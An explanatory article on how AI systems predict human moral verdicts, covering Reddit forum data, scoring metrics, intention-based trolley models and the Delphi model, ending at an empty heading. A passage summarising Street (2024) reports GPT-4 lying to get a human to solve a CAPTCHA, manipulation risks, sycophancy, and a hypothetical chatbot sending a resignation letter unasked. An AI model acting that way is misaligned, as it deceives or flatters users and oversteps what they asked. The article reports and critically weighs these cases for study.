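# Predicting human moral judgements with AI, and using the predictions in conversation

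## What it means to predict a moral judgement

People judge one another's actions as right or wrong, and they often guess how others will judge their own. Psychologists and computer scientists have built AI systems that take a description of an act and estimate how wrong people will find it. Such estimates have a practical use in chatbots, because people bring their quarrels to them, and a useful reply depends partly on a good estimate of how the user sees the matter, or how someone the user has upset will see it.

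A user who promised to help a friend move house on Saturday but went to a concert instead might ask a chatbot how the friend will take it. Broken promises like this are common. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) used a text classifier to sort 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts into 29 kinds of dilemma, and found a broken promise in 9.0% of them. The study also asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time they had worried about being in the wrong, and more than 10% described a broken promise.

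The user has asked for a prediction. The chatbot might answer that her friend will be hurt and will think she behaved badly, and she will soon find out whether that was correct. His judgement does not settle whether she did behave badly. If he forgives everyone everything, the accurate prediction is that he won't mind, but she may still have treated him badly. What the chatbot should tell her is a further question. It could give the prediction bluntly or soften it, ask why she went, or suggest that she ring him tonight. Knowing how he will judge her, and even whether she did wrong, does not settle which of these replies is best.

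The choice matters partly because telling people a forecast can change their opinions. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people each judge two dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and rate their confidence. Some participants then saw what fractions of forum users had agreed and disagreed with them, without any arguments, and everyone answered again. Those who saw the split changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of judgements, against 5.3% in the control group. Where confidence could still rise, it rose in 25.9% of judgements, against 8.6% in the control group. The dilemmas were strangers', and people may be less willing to change their view of their own conduct. Still, a chatbot that tells a user most people would side with her may also be changing her opinion.

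### Verdicts, stances and other minds

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend and feel, and to predict what they will do or think. In the case of the broken promise, both the chatbot and the friend need it. The chatbot has to estimate what the friend will think, which depends on whether he believes she forgot or remembered and went to the concert anyway. The forum's verdicts also depend on intention, but only slightly. Yudkin and colleagues found that on average 34.7% of verdicts went against the writer in posts about unintended harm, and 39.2% in posts about intentional harm. They point out that people write in about cases they find uncertain, so the most blatant acts probably never reach the forum, which may explain why the gap is so small.

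A moral verdict is a person's judgement of a particular act, such as that it was wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Researchers often collect verdicts by showing people a vignette (a short written scenario) and asking them to rate the act on a numerical scale. A moral stance is a person's position on a contested moral question, such as abortion or assisted dying. The friend's view that she let him down is a verdict, and a single new fact could change it, such as learning that she had sent her brother to carry the boxes. His view of assisted dying is a stance, and nothing that happened on Saturday bears on it. So if a system predicts verdicts well, that is only weak evidence that it can predict stances.

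Either can be the object of a descriptive prediction, which is a claim about what people will judge rather than about what is right. A survey can refute the claim that most people will blame her, but it can't refute the claim that she is to blame without a further argument that the majority is a reliable guide. A system that predicted the verdicts of slave owners with perfect accuracy would predict that they approve of slavery.

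### Whose judgement

Predicting "what people will think" can mean predicting the average rating, the spread of ratings, or one person's rating. If ten people rate the broken promise on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good) and all choose −2, the average is −2. If five choose −4 and five choose 0, the average is still −2, but every rater is two points away from it. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell whether the raters agree that the act is mildly wrong or are sharply divided.

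To describe how people split, a model has to predict the response distribution, which is the share of people who choose each answer. If there are only two possible verdicts, one number is enough. Chen and colleagues use the share of verdicts on the minority side, which they call controversy. It ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, when the sides are equal.

The user who went to the concert wants a different kind of prediction, since she is asking about one man. Averages are easier to predict than individual judgements because personal quirks tend to cancel out across many ratings, whereas they make up a large part of any one person's judgement. Data on individuals are also thin. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), a study of the same forum that takes account of the age and gender of both the writer and the person judging, uses 126,716 comments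 from 18,111 commenters, or about seven verdicts each. Even with age and gender, that is little information for predicting one person's judgement, and a chatbot given one paragraph about the friend has less.

### Correlation and absolute error

Researchers often score predicted ratings in one of two ways, and the same predictions can do well on one and poorly on the other. Correlation, written r, measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Absolute error is the distance between a predicted rating and the human rating, in points on the rating scale, and researchers usually average it over all the acts in the test.

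Suppose people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model predicts −4, 0 and 4. Both sets average 0, so the numerator of the correlation r is the sum of the paired products, (−2)(−4) + (0)(0) + (2)(4) = 16. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(8 × 32), which is also 16. So r is 1, a perfect score, even though the predictions are off by 2, 0 and 2 points, a mean absolute error of 1.33.

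| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | r | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2 | 0 | 2 | | |
| Model that exaggerates | −4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Model that is too lenient | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Model that always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1.33 |

The exaggerating model ranks the acts correctly but would still mislead the user badly, because it would predict outrage where the friend is only annoyed. Measured by absolute error alone, it does no better than a model that gives every act the same rating.

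Correlation also depends on which acts are in the test. If they range from murder to returning a lost wallet, any model that can separate the two extremes will get a high r, even if it can't predict whether people mind a broken promise more than a late arrival. Everyday advice mostly involves these finer distinctions.

### The forum and the foundations

Much of the evidence on everyday moral judgements comes from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. It opened in 2013 and now has 2.8 million visitors a week. Commenters vote with a label: YTA (you're the asshole), NTA (not the asshole), ESH (everyone sucks here), NAH (no assholes here) or INFO (more information needed). After 18 hours, a bot displays the top-scoring comment's label as the community's verdict (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000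 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*).

That official verdict doesn't show how much commenters disagreed, since the same NTA tag can sit above a near-unanimous thread or an almost evenly split one. The labels are also unbalanced. Nguyen and colleagues found that NTA was the verdict on 55% of posts in 2019, so a program that always answered NTA would have been right 55% of the time. Some published accuracy figures are for the easier task of identifying the verdict that a comment advocates. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, 2022), BERT, an early language model, reached 86% on that task but 62% when predicting the verdict on a post. Another problem is that newer models may have seen the old threads, including the verdicts, in their training text. To reduce that overlap, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*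 (2026) uses 2,939 posts, all from January to March 2025.

"Asshole" may also not mean "in the wrong", because the word condemns a person's character, while a moral verdict concerns an act. To check this, Yudkin and colleagues had a separate group rate how far the people in their American sample had been in the wrong. Across the 29 kinds of dilemma, the share of forum votes against the writer correlated with these ratings at r = 0.68, which is strong but leaves more than half of the variation between kinds unexplained. No absolute error can be reported, because one measure is a percentage of votes and the other is a rating on a scale. Reddit's users are also young, with 44% of them aged 18 to 29.

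Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations. The theory is descriptive, and it could help with prediction because people weight the foundations differently. Progressives put care and equality first, while conservatives treat all six as important, according to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. The main dispute is over whether the foundations are separate at all. Gray and Pratt (2024) argue in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* that perceptions of harm run through all moral judgement. The forum data only partly support the theory. Yudkin and colleagues, Gray among them, found that several kinds of dilemma,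 including misrepresentation and violations of privacy, had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. However, they measured the foundations with a dictionary of moral words, and a story can be about loyalty without using any of the dictionary's words for it.

### Street's conjectures

Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, considers what would follow if large language models had theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. Tests of this ability had given mixed results at the time, with larger models doing better. People consider the beliefs and desires behind an act when they decide how responsible someone is for it, so a model that can infer those beliefs and desires should be more likely to reach the same verdicts. Street imagines a user whose friend has left them off an invitation list. A chatbot might suggest that, if the friend didn't do it on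 purpose, there is perhaps no reason to hold a grudge.

People who judge an outcome to be morally impermissible are also more likely to assume that somebody caused it intentionally. A model needs to reproduce this tendency to predict human judgements, but perhaps should be free of it when helping to decide who is to blame. Street suggests holding models that help assign blame to a more objective standard, because most legal systems tie culpability to intent.

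Theory of mind could also help a chatbot adapt what it says, for example by taking a gentler tone with someone in distress or leaving out what the user already knows. But a deceiver also needs to foresee what a listener will believe. Street cites an episode in which GPT-4 got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by claiming to be a person with a visual impairment. Advertisers or political campaigns could use the same ability to manipulate people, which roughly means influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning. The user would have trouble noticing, since the manipulation may lie in what the reply leaves out.

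Short-term pleasing can happen without a bad actor. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that leave existing biases alone. A model that can predict which answer will please is well placed to give it, for example by telling the user with the broken promise that her friend will understand. Common training methods reward the responses people rate highly, which may already push models towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

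On this account, a model that infers badly might treat a complaint about a boss as a wish to resign, and send a resignation letter for the user. Greater accuracy makes such errors less likely, but it also exposes users to a greater risk of manipulation and deception, because the model has more information about them.

These claims are all conjectures, and Street presents them as such. The paper reports no experiment, and it recommends that researchers find out whether models adapt their replies to users' mental states at all. Its support comes largely from studies of people, along with a few incidents that prove less than they seem to. The CAPTCHA episode, for example, shows that a model produced a lie that worked, but not that it had modelled the listener's mind. The conjectures can be tested, though. Researchers can measure how closely a model's verdicts match people's, and whether the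 advice that users like best is also the advice that serves them. The claim about moral judgement is the easiest to test directly, because researchers can write the beliefs and intentions into a model explicitly and check whether it produces human verdicts.

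## Verdicts computed from beliefs and intentions

A program that computes verdicts from beliefs and intentions needs some estimate of how much these matter to people compared with what actually happened. Psychologists study this by varying mental states and outcomes separately. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) crossed two beliefs with two outcomes, giving four versions of every story. In one story, a woman puts white powder from a nearby container into a friend's coffee. The versions differ in whether she thinks the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it actually is. Tsoi (2018) calls the woman Grace and names each version.

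| | The powder is sugar and the friend is fine | The powder is poison and the friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Accidental and attempted harm are the informative versions, because in the other two, belief and outcome support the same verdict. A program with no theory of mind would get those two right just by checking whether anyone died.

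Young and Saxe (2008) used the same four versions in a follow-up, *The neural basis of belief encoding and integration in moral judgment*. In a brain scanner, 17 Harvard undergraduates rated the actions in 48 such scenarios from 1 (forbidden) to 3 (permissible). The average rating was 1.2 when the protagonist believed she was causing harm and 2.2 when she believed she wasn't. It was 2.1 when someone died and 2.5 when no one did. One of these numbers is probably a misprint, since the belief pair averages 1.7 and the outcome pair 2.3, and in a balanced design both pairs should have the same mean. But the statistical tests also show a larger effect for belief, so belief probably did affect the ratings more than outcome, even if the reported sizes of the effects are wrong.

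Young children weigh intentions and outcomes differently from adults. By the age of five they can usually say where a character will look for an object that someone moved in her absence, which requires keeping track of her false belief. But they don't use beliefs much in their verdicts when the outcome suggests the opposite judgement. Young and Saxe recount that five-year-olds think worse of a man who accidentally sends a traveller the wrong way than of one who tries to mislead him and accidentally sends him the right way.

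Some adults also judge by outcome. MIT News describes a study of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotional responses. The patients heard about the woman who gives her friend what she thinks is poison, and concluded that no harm was done because the friend survived. Healthy adults vary less, but *Innocent intentions* (Young and Saxe, 2009) found that some forgive accidents more readily than others. An average weight for belief will therefore predict some people's verdicts better than others'.

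### Wrongness and blame come apart

How much the outcome matters depends a good deal on which question the researcher asks. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drive home drunk from the same bar. One hits a tree and the other hits a girl. In Massachusetts the first can expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison, although their behaviour seems equally wrong.

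To test whether ordinary judgements follow this pattern, Cushman wrote eight stories in which belief, desire and outcome varied independently. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. Depending on the version, she does or doesn't want to burn her partner's hand, she does or doesn't think the heat will reach it, and the partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Each story had eight versions, one for each combination. Visitors to a website each answered one question about the stories, with 160 people per question. The table gives the share of the differences in answers between versions that each factor explained.

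| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief matters most throughout. Cushman illustrates why with the example of serving a guest a cake. Serving it is wrong if I believe it is poisoned, even if I wish him no harm, but hoping that it is poisoned hardly seems wrong if I don't believe it is. The outcome barely affects judgements of wrongness but explains about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. These shares are specific to the stories, in which the harms are injuries like a burned hand or a broken ankle. The outcome might have counted for more if the victim had died.

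The effects were mostly additive. Jenny's intentions affected blame just as much when her partner was unharmed as when her partner was injured. This was a surprise because attribution theory, a long-standing account of how people explain behaviour, held that there is no blame without harm, which implies that her intentions should make no difference when her partner is unharmed. People even blamed her slightly when she injured her partner by pure accident.

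A further experiment changed the case in which Jenny's partner escaped injury by luck. The partner still let go of Jenny's piece of metal, but then, by coincidence, picked up another hot piece and got burned. Participants assigned Jenny markedly less blame and punishment than when nobody got burned. Their judgements of wrongness fell only slightly, and the three factors kept roughly the same importance.

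Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the mind behind it. When the partner is burned by another piece of metal, people look for the cause of the burn and clear Jenny. When there is no burn, they have no cause to look for, so they judge her by her bad intention. This prediction is odd enough that its success is some evidence for the explanation. Cushman also cites brain-imaging work by Young and colleagues, who found signs of mental conflict specifically in cases of accidental harm, where the two processes should disagree.

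So when a user asks a chatbot "how will he judge me?", there may be several answers. Suppose the friend in the broken-promise example hurt his back carrying a wardrobe alone. He may well blame the user more than if the move had gone smoothly, without thinking that going to the concert was any more wrong. A system trained on ratings of wrongness would tend to miss the added blame.

In these experiments, the stories state what the agent believed and wanted. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess, and Street noted that a bad outcome makes them more likely to assume intent. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of when minds matter to moral judgement, calls this "backwards inference". For example, a friend with a bad back may find it harder to believe that she simply forgot.

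### From a trolley problem to a permissibility score

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) turned this kind of reasoning into a working computation. Earlier programs could infer beliefs and desires from behaviour by assuming that people act rationally. But they could not represent intentions, so they could not separate what someone was trying to achieve from what she merely foresaw. The distinction matters in ethics because the traditional doctrine of double effect treats intending a harm as worse than accepting it as a side effect.

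Their cases are trolley problems. In the standard one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track where it will kill one person.

The computation starts with an influence diagram, a chart of the agent's decision as she sees it. Some nodes stand for her choices (throw the switch or not), some for facts about the world (which track the trolley takes, who gets hit), and some for how much she values each result. Arrows show what depends on what. A policy, σ, is a setting of all her choices, and its expected utility is

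EU(σ) = Σ P(ζ | σ) U(ζ),

where ζ is a possible outcome, P its probability under that policy and U its total value to her. The model assumes that she follows the best policy, σ*. It then picks out the outcome she can optimistically foresee, which is the ζ with the highest value of U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ*). If each life counts for one unit, throwing the switch earns 5 for the people saved and −1 for the man killed, or 4 altogether.

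She foresees both the man's death and the rescue. To determine which she intends, the model deletes part of the diagram and recomputes the best policy. She would still throw the switch if the man were not on the side track, so his death is a side effect. Removing the five would change the best policy to leaving the switch alone, so she intends to save them. Formally, an intention is the smallest set of nodes whose removal would change the best policy.

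This test can distinguish some cases that counting deaths can't. In the loop variant, the side track curves back to the main line, and the trolley will still kill the five unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. Throwing the switch saves four lives on balance, as in the standard case, but people judge it less permissible in the loop. The model's explanation is that the agent intends to hit the man, because diverting the trolley would be useless if it didn't hit him. She doesn't intend his death, since a collision he survived would also stop the trolley.

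Intentions also cover later steps in a plan. Suppose an agent saves one person by sending the trolley towards five, and a second switch can then divert it onto an empty track. The first throw puts five people in danger, but the model still treats the agent as intending to save everyone, because the best plan includes throwing the second switch.

#### Guessing what the agent wants

All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent values. Usually he doesn't, and someone who throws the switch might conceivably want the man on the side track dead. The model therefore considers many possible agents and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

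P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I).

Here A is the action, I the intention, D the agent's desires and N the norms she follows, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In practice the program draws desires and norms at random, works out what an agent with them would do, and discards every draw that doesn't produce the observed action. It then uses the share of the remaining agents who meant harm as the probability that the observed agent did.

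The case with five people on the main track and one on the side track can be worked out by hand. In the fitted model, there is a 10% prior chance that the agent wants as many people dead as possible. Otherwise there is a 5% chance, for each track separately, that she wants the people on it dead. The value she puts on each group also varies by a random factor. If this factor averages 1 and we ignore the model's small penalty for throwing a switch, an agent who wants everyone to live will value the five above the one with probability 5/(5 + 1), or 5/6.

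| What the agent wants | Prior probability | Chance that she throws the switch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 0.812 | 5/6 | 0.677 |
| The five to live and the one to die | 0.043 | 1 | 0.043 |
| Everyone to die | 0.102 | 1/6 | 0.017 |
| The five to die and the one to live | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.737. Agents who wanted the man on the side track dead contribute 0.060 of that, so the probability that she intended harm is 0.060/0.737, or about 8%. Before she threw the switch, it was over 14%. It fell because a person who wanted as many deaths as possible would usually have left the switch alone.

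#### Turning intention into permissibility

The last step combines two scores. One depends on the probability of an intention to harm, P(harm), and the other on Δ, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

- intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − P(harm) − 0.7)))
- lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × Δ))
- permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

With P(harm) at 0.08, the intention score is about 0.82. Saving four lives on balance gives a lives score of 0.77. The permissibility is then 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.81, so the prediction is that about 81% of people will call the act permissible.

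If one person is instead on the main track and five are on the side track, P(harm) rises to 0.49 by the same hand calculation, because an agent who wants everyone to live rarely has reason to kill five to save one. The intention score drops to 0.21, the lives score to 0.23, and the permissibility to 0.22. The greater loss of life lowers permissibility both directly, through the lives score, and indirectly, as evidence about the agent's motives.

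In the experiment, 100 online participants judged 11 arrangements of people on the tracks, some including the agent's brother. They said whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether the agent had done it to kill the people on one track or to save those on the other. They also used a slider to say whether she believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones do. In every arrangement, more participants thought she was trying to save people than thought she was trying to kill people.

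The inference is harder when one of the people at risk is the agent's brother. If she saves him at the cost of two strangers, she may be putting family first, which people tend to find permissible. If she kills him to save two strangers, she may believe that all lives are equal, or she may have wanted him dead. To account for this, the model includes a norm of valuing loved ones more, with a prior probability of 55%. An agent who follows this norm values a brother as much as 30 strangers.

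Overall, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97. That is impressive for a program that reasons from a diagram, but the test was easy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no check on new cases, and they give values for five adjustable parameters, besides the four constants in the two curves. That gives the model quite a lot of freedom to fit a few dozen averages from closely related stories. Overfitting is less of a worry because a version with only three of the parameters still reached 0.95. The paper gives no absolute error, and it remains unclear how the model would do outside trolley problems.

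The experiment also didn't include anyone with a false belief. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave uncertain beliefs to future work, but the extension to Grace's coffee looks fairly natural. The modeller would draw the diagram to match what Grace believes. If she mistakes poison for sugar, she doesn't foresee her friend's death, so she can't have intended it. If she mistakes sugar for poison, and stirs it in only because she thinks it will kill her friend, she intends the death even though it doesn't happen.

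The lives score is harder to set, because the modeller has to decide whether to count the deaths Grace expected or the deaths that occurred. Cushman's results suggest counting the deaths she expected when predicting judgements of permissibility, and adding a term for the harm she actually caused when predicting judgements of blame.

### Learning whose welfare a person counts

The trolley model starts with assumptions about what people want. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, asked how someone might learn this from watching others, as a child does. In their model, a person's utility mixes her own welfare with everybody else's:

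Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) Rᵢ + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ Rⱼ.

Rᵢ is person i's own welfare, γᵢ sets how much she cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j. People don't always choose the best option, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. A high β means the person nearly always takes the best option, and a β of 0 means she chooses at random.

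Suppose that helping the friend with the boxes would have lowered the user's welfare by 2 units and raised his by 6, compared with going to the concert. He thinks it equally likely that she is generous (γ = 0.5) or rather selfish (γ = 0.1), and sets α and β to 1. For a generous person, helping is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 6 = 2. For a selfish one, it is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 6 = −1.2. The formula gives the generous person a 12% chance of skipping the move and the selfish person a 77% chance. When he hears about the concert, his probability that she is generous falls from 50% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.77), or about 13%.

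That is a large drop for one Saturday, and it depends on her having chosen the concert over helping him. If she forgot, she never weighed his welfare against the concert, so he learns much less about her regard for him, though he may think that people remember what they care about. He may resent a lack of regard as well as the lost help, and on this account he can estimate her regard only by working out what she knew.

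The model builds each αᵢⱼ from a few kinds of relationship, because a separate weight for every pair of people would take far too long to learn. The relationships are family, membership of the same group, being a fellow human, a history of mutual help, and belonging to a wider circle of people who cooperate. Another weight covers the self. An observer who learns that a woman puts family first can predict how she will treat a cousin the observer has never met.

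The model also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, scattered around a group average. This lets the observer make a reasonable guess about someone he has hardly seen, but it also means he treats her as typical of her group until he has seen more of her.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learning in a simulated society of 20 agents and did not compare it with human ratings. The learner mostly observed its own relatives and group. It soon inferred their values but stayed uncertain about outsiders' values, even though it was given every agent's family and group. The smallest run they illustrate has 500 observed decisions, an average of 25 per agent. By comparison, the Reddit data have about seven verdicts per commenter, and real people are surely more complicated than these agents.

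A learner in this model keeps its estimate of other people's values separate from its own values, so it can predict a selfish person's choices without becoming selfish. It may then move its own values towards those of people it cares about, or adjust them to fit its feelings for a particular person, such as a new friend from another group. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) took a related approach in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, learning from people's real judgements about what autonomous vehicles should do.

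### Wrongs without an intention to harm

These models do best on harms that someone might have intended. Young and Saxe (2011) found that intent makes a large difference to judgements of harm, but it seems to matter less when people object to an act as impure, as they do with incest. Ignorance excuses Grace more than it excuses a couple who don't know that they are siblings. A program that gave intention the same weight in both cases would be too lenient towards the couple or too harsh on Grace.

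Other acts do no harm and are not meant to, but can still seem wrong because they would be harmful if everyone did them. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2021) presents a computational model of this reasoning too, which people express by asking "What if everybody did that?" The modeller has to know what would happen if many people acted alike, which a diagram of one person's decision doesn't contain.

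Calculations based on welfare and intentions can also miss the effect of promises and roles. If the user had sent her brother to carry the boxes, the friend's move might have gone well and a welfare calculation would show no loss to him, but he could still feel that she had broken her word. A lifeguard and a passer-by who both fail to rescue a swimmer may have the same options and intentions, but most people would probably blame the lifeguard more.

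A modeller can add a penalty for breaking promises and another for neglecting a job. But with enough such additions, the model can fit almost any pattern of judgements, so a good fit is no longer evidence that people reason that way. Testing the model on new cases would help.

Modelling the trolley cases also took labour, because somebody had to decide for each one what the options were, who could be hurt and which effects mattered. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) removed some of this work with a model that judges agents in moving visual scenes. The model uses rough theories of physics and psychology to infer what an action reveals about the agent's mind and what part the action played in causing the outcome. But a user would describe a row with her sister in words, which would still have to be converted into an animation or an influence diagram before models like these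 could judge it.

### Language models and the same factors

A language model can read the account as written, but it may not weigh belief, intention and outcome as people do, even if its ratings are close to theirs on average. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on stories from 24 cognitive science papers, marking each story with the factors that the original experimenters had varied. In the moral dilemmas, these included whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the victim would have died anyway. Newer models agreed with people more than older ones did, but often weighted the factors quite differently. A model that weights them differently can do well on a familiar mix of stories and go wrong when the factors occur in new combinations.

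A language model's agreement with people may also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o, had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models were also inclined to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The study concerns actions and omissions, not accidents and attempts, but anyone who tests a language model on Grace's coffee should still ask both whether her act was permissible and whether it was forbidden.

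Part of the disagreement about such results is over whether language models have theory of mind at all. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) gave models and adults questions about mental states nested up to six levels deep, such as what one character thinks another wants a third to believe. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better at the sixth level.

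Ullman (2023), however, had found in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that GPT-3.5 could fail a standard test after a small change. In the original test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

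Ullman argues that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a model could earn the score by recognising a familiar kind of puzzle. But the model may have misunderstood what transparency implies rather than how minds work, and people also make mistakes on reworded puzzles. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, though the worry applies to newer models too, since famous tests and their answers are all over the internet.

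The result most relevant to moral judgement may come from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). In one of its stories, a woman in a supermarket takes a can of crisps to the till, unable to see that the crisps are mouldy. Across the stories, GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the character didn't know about the problem, but it was right only about half the time on what the character would do next. When asked whether the character's behaviour was reasonable, such as paying for the mouldy crisps, it was right in only about 15% of stories, far worse than guessing.

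The five-year-olds do much the same when they follow a false belief but still judge the man by where the traveller ended up. A chatbot with this weakness could correctly report that Grace thought the powder was sugar and still overestimate how harshly people would judge her. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, did considerably better but still had trouble with the question about reasonableness. Later models may have overcome the weakness, but a high score on questions about belief wouldn't show this.

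## Delphi: a model trained on crowd judgements

Delphi takes a description of an act and returns a short verdict, without first working out what anyone believed or intended. If a user types "ignoring a phone call from my friend", it answers "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released it as a public website in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers, people who label examples online for pay, and described the model in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They later published a peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

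### From rules of thumb to verdicts

Jiang and colleagues took the judgements from four existing datasets and called the result the Commonsense Norm Bank.

| Dataset | Examples | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, labelled for offensive implications |
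| ETHICS | 21,000 | Brief scenarios with clear-cut verdicts |

The 1.7 million training examples come from a smaller number of human judgements, because the researchers often made several examples out of one original. For example, they reversed the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to reject the reversed version. About 478,000 examples are statements like these, which Delphi has to accept or reject. In the other 1.2 million, the input is an act or a question, such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?" Delphi classifies the act as positive, negative or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and adds a verdict in words.

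The researchers started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used a version called UNICORN, already trained on commonsense questions, because many moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging a request that a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get a shock. They then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, making four passes through the data.

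Unlike the trolley model in the previous section, Delphi doesn't need a diagram of the agent's decision and has no separate quantity for belief or intention. Some Moral Stories examples mention what the character intended, so Delphi could learn that intentions matter, but only in the same way it learns that any other words in the description matter.

This makes Delphi far easier to use, since it accepts almost any sentence. But nothing in its design guarantees that Grace's mistake about the powder will count in her favour. Delphi also doesn't assign a probability to malice, so the modeller can't inspect and correct that probability if the verdict on her is too harsh.

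### Accuracy and changes of context

Delphi did much better than the general language models of its day on Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. The comparison is now out of date, because the newest model in it, GPT-4, is from 2023.

| Model | Norm Bank examples it had seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The training set | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | A few in the prompt | 82.8% |
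| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't give language models the full ability to predict human moral judgements. But the comparison is rather uneven, because Delphi was trained on the same datasets that supplied the test, while GPT-4's prompt contained no examples. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from a few examples in its prompt, which suggests that much of its initial deficit arose because the prompt hadn't shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

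The meaning of "accuracy" is also not entirely clear. In one place the paper describes the 92.8% as the share of predictions that matched crowdworkers' labels. But in its human evaluation, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority view counted. That test is easier to pass, because "it's rude" and "it's understandable" might both be plausible verdicts on the same act.

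Delphi was good at adjusting to added context. It said that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. It said that ignoring the boss's phone call during working hours was wrong, but that it was okay for someone in a meeting. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test such changes, and Delphi beat GPT-3 on them by 16.1 percentage points. When extra context shifted people's verdicts, Delphi's always shifted in the same direction, and it matched the size of the shift 74.5% of the time.

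Delphi may have learned which phrases usually excuse an act, even though the bear example looks like reasoning about intentions because only the agent's purpose changes. One of the showcase examples in the 2021 preprint suggests this. Delphi answered "it's dangerous" to "mixing bleach with ammonia", but "it's okay" when "for an experiment" was added, although the mixture gives off toxic gas whatever the purpose. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers acknowledged a similar weakness with unlawful acts. They wrote that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

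### The public demo

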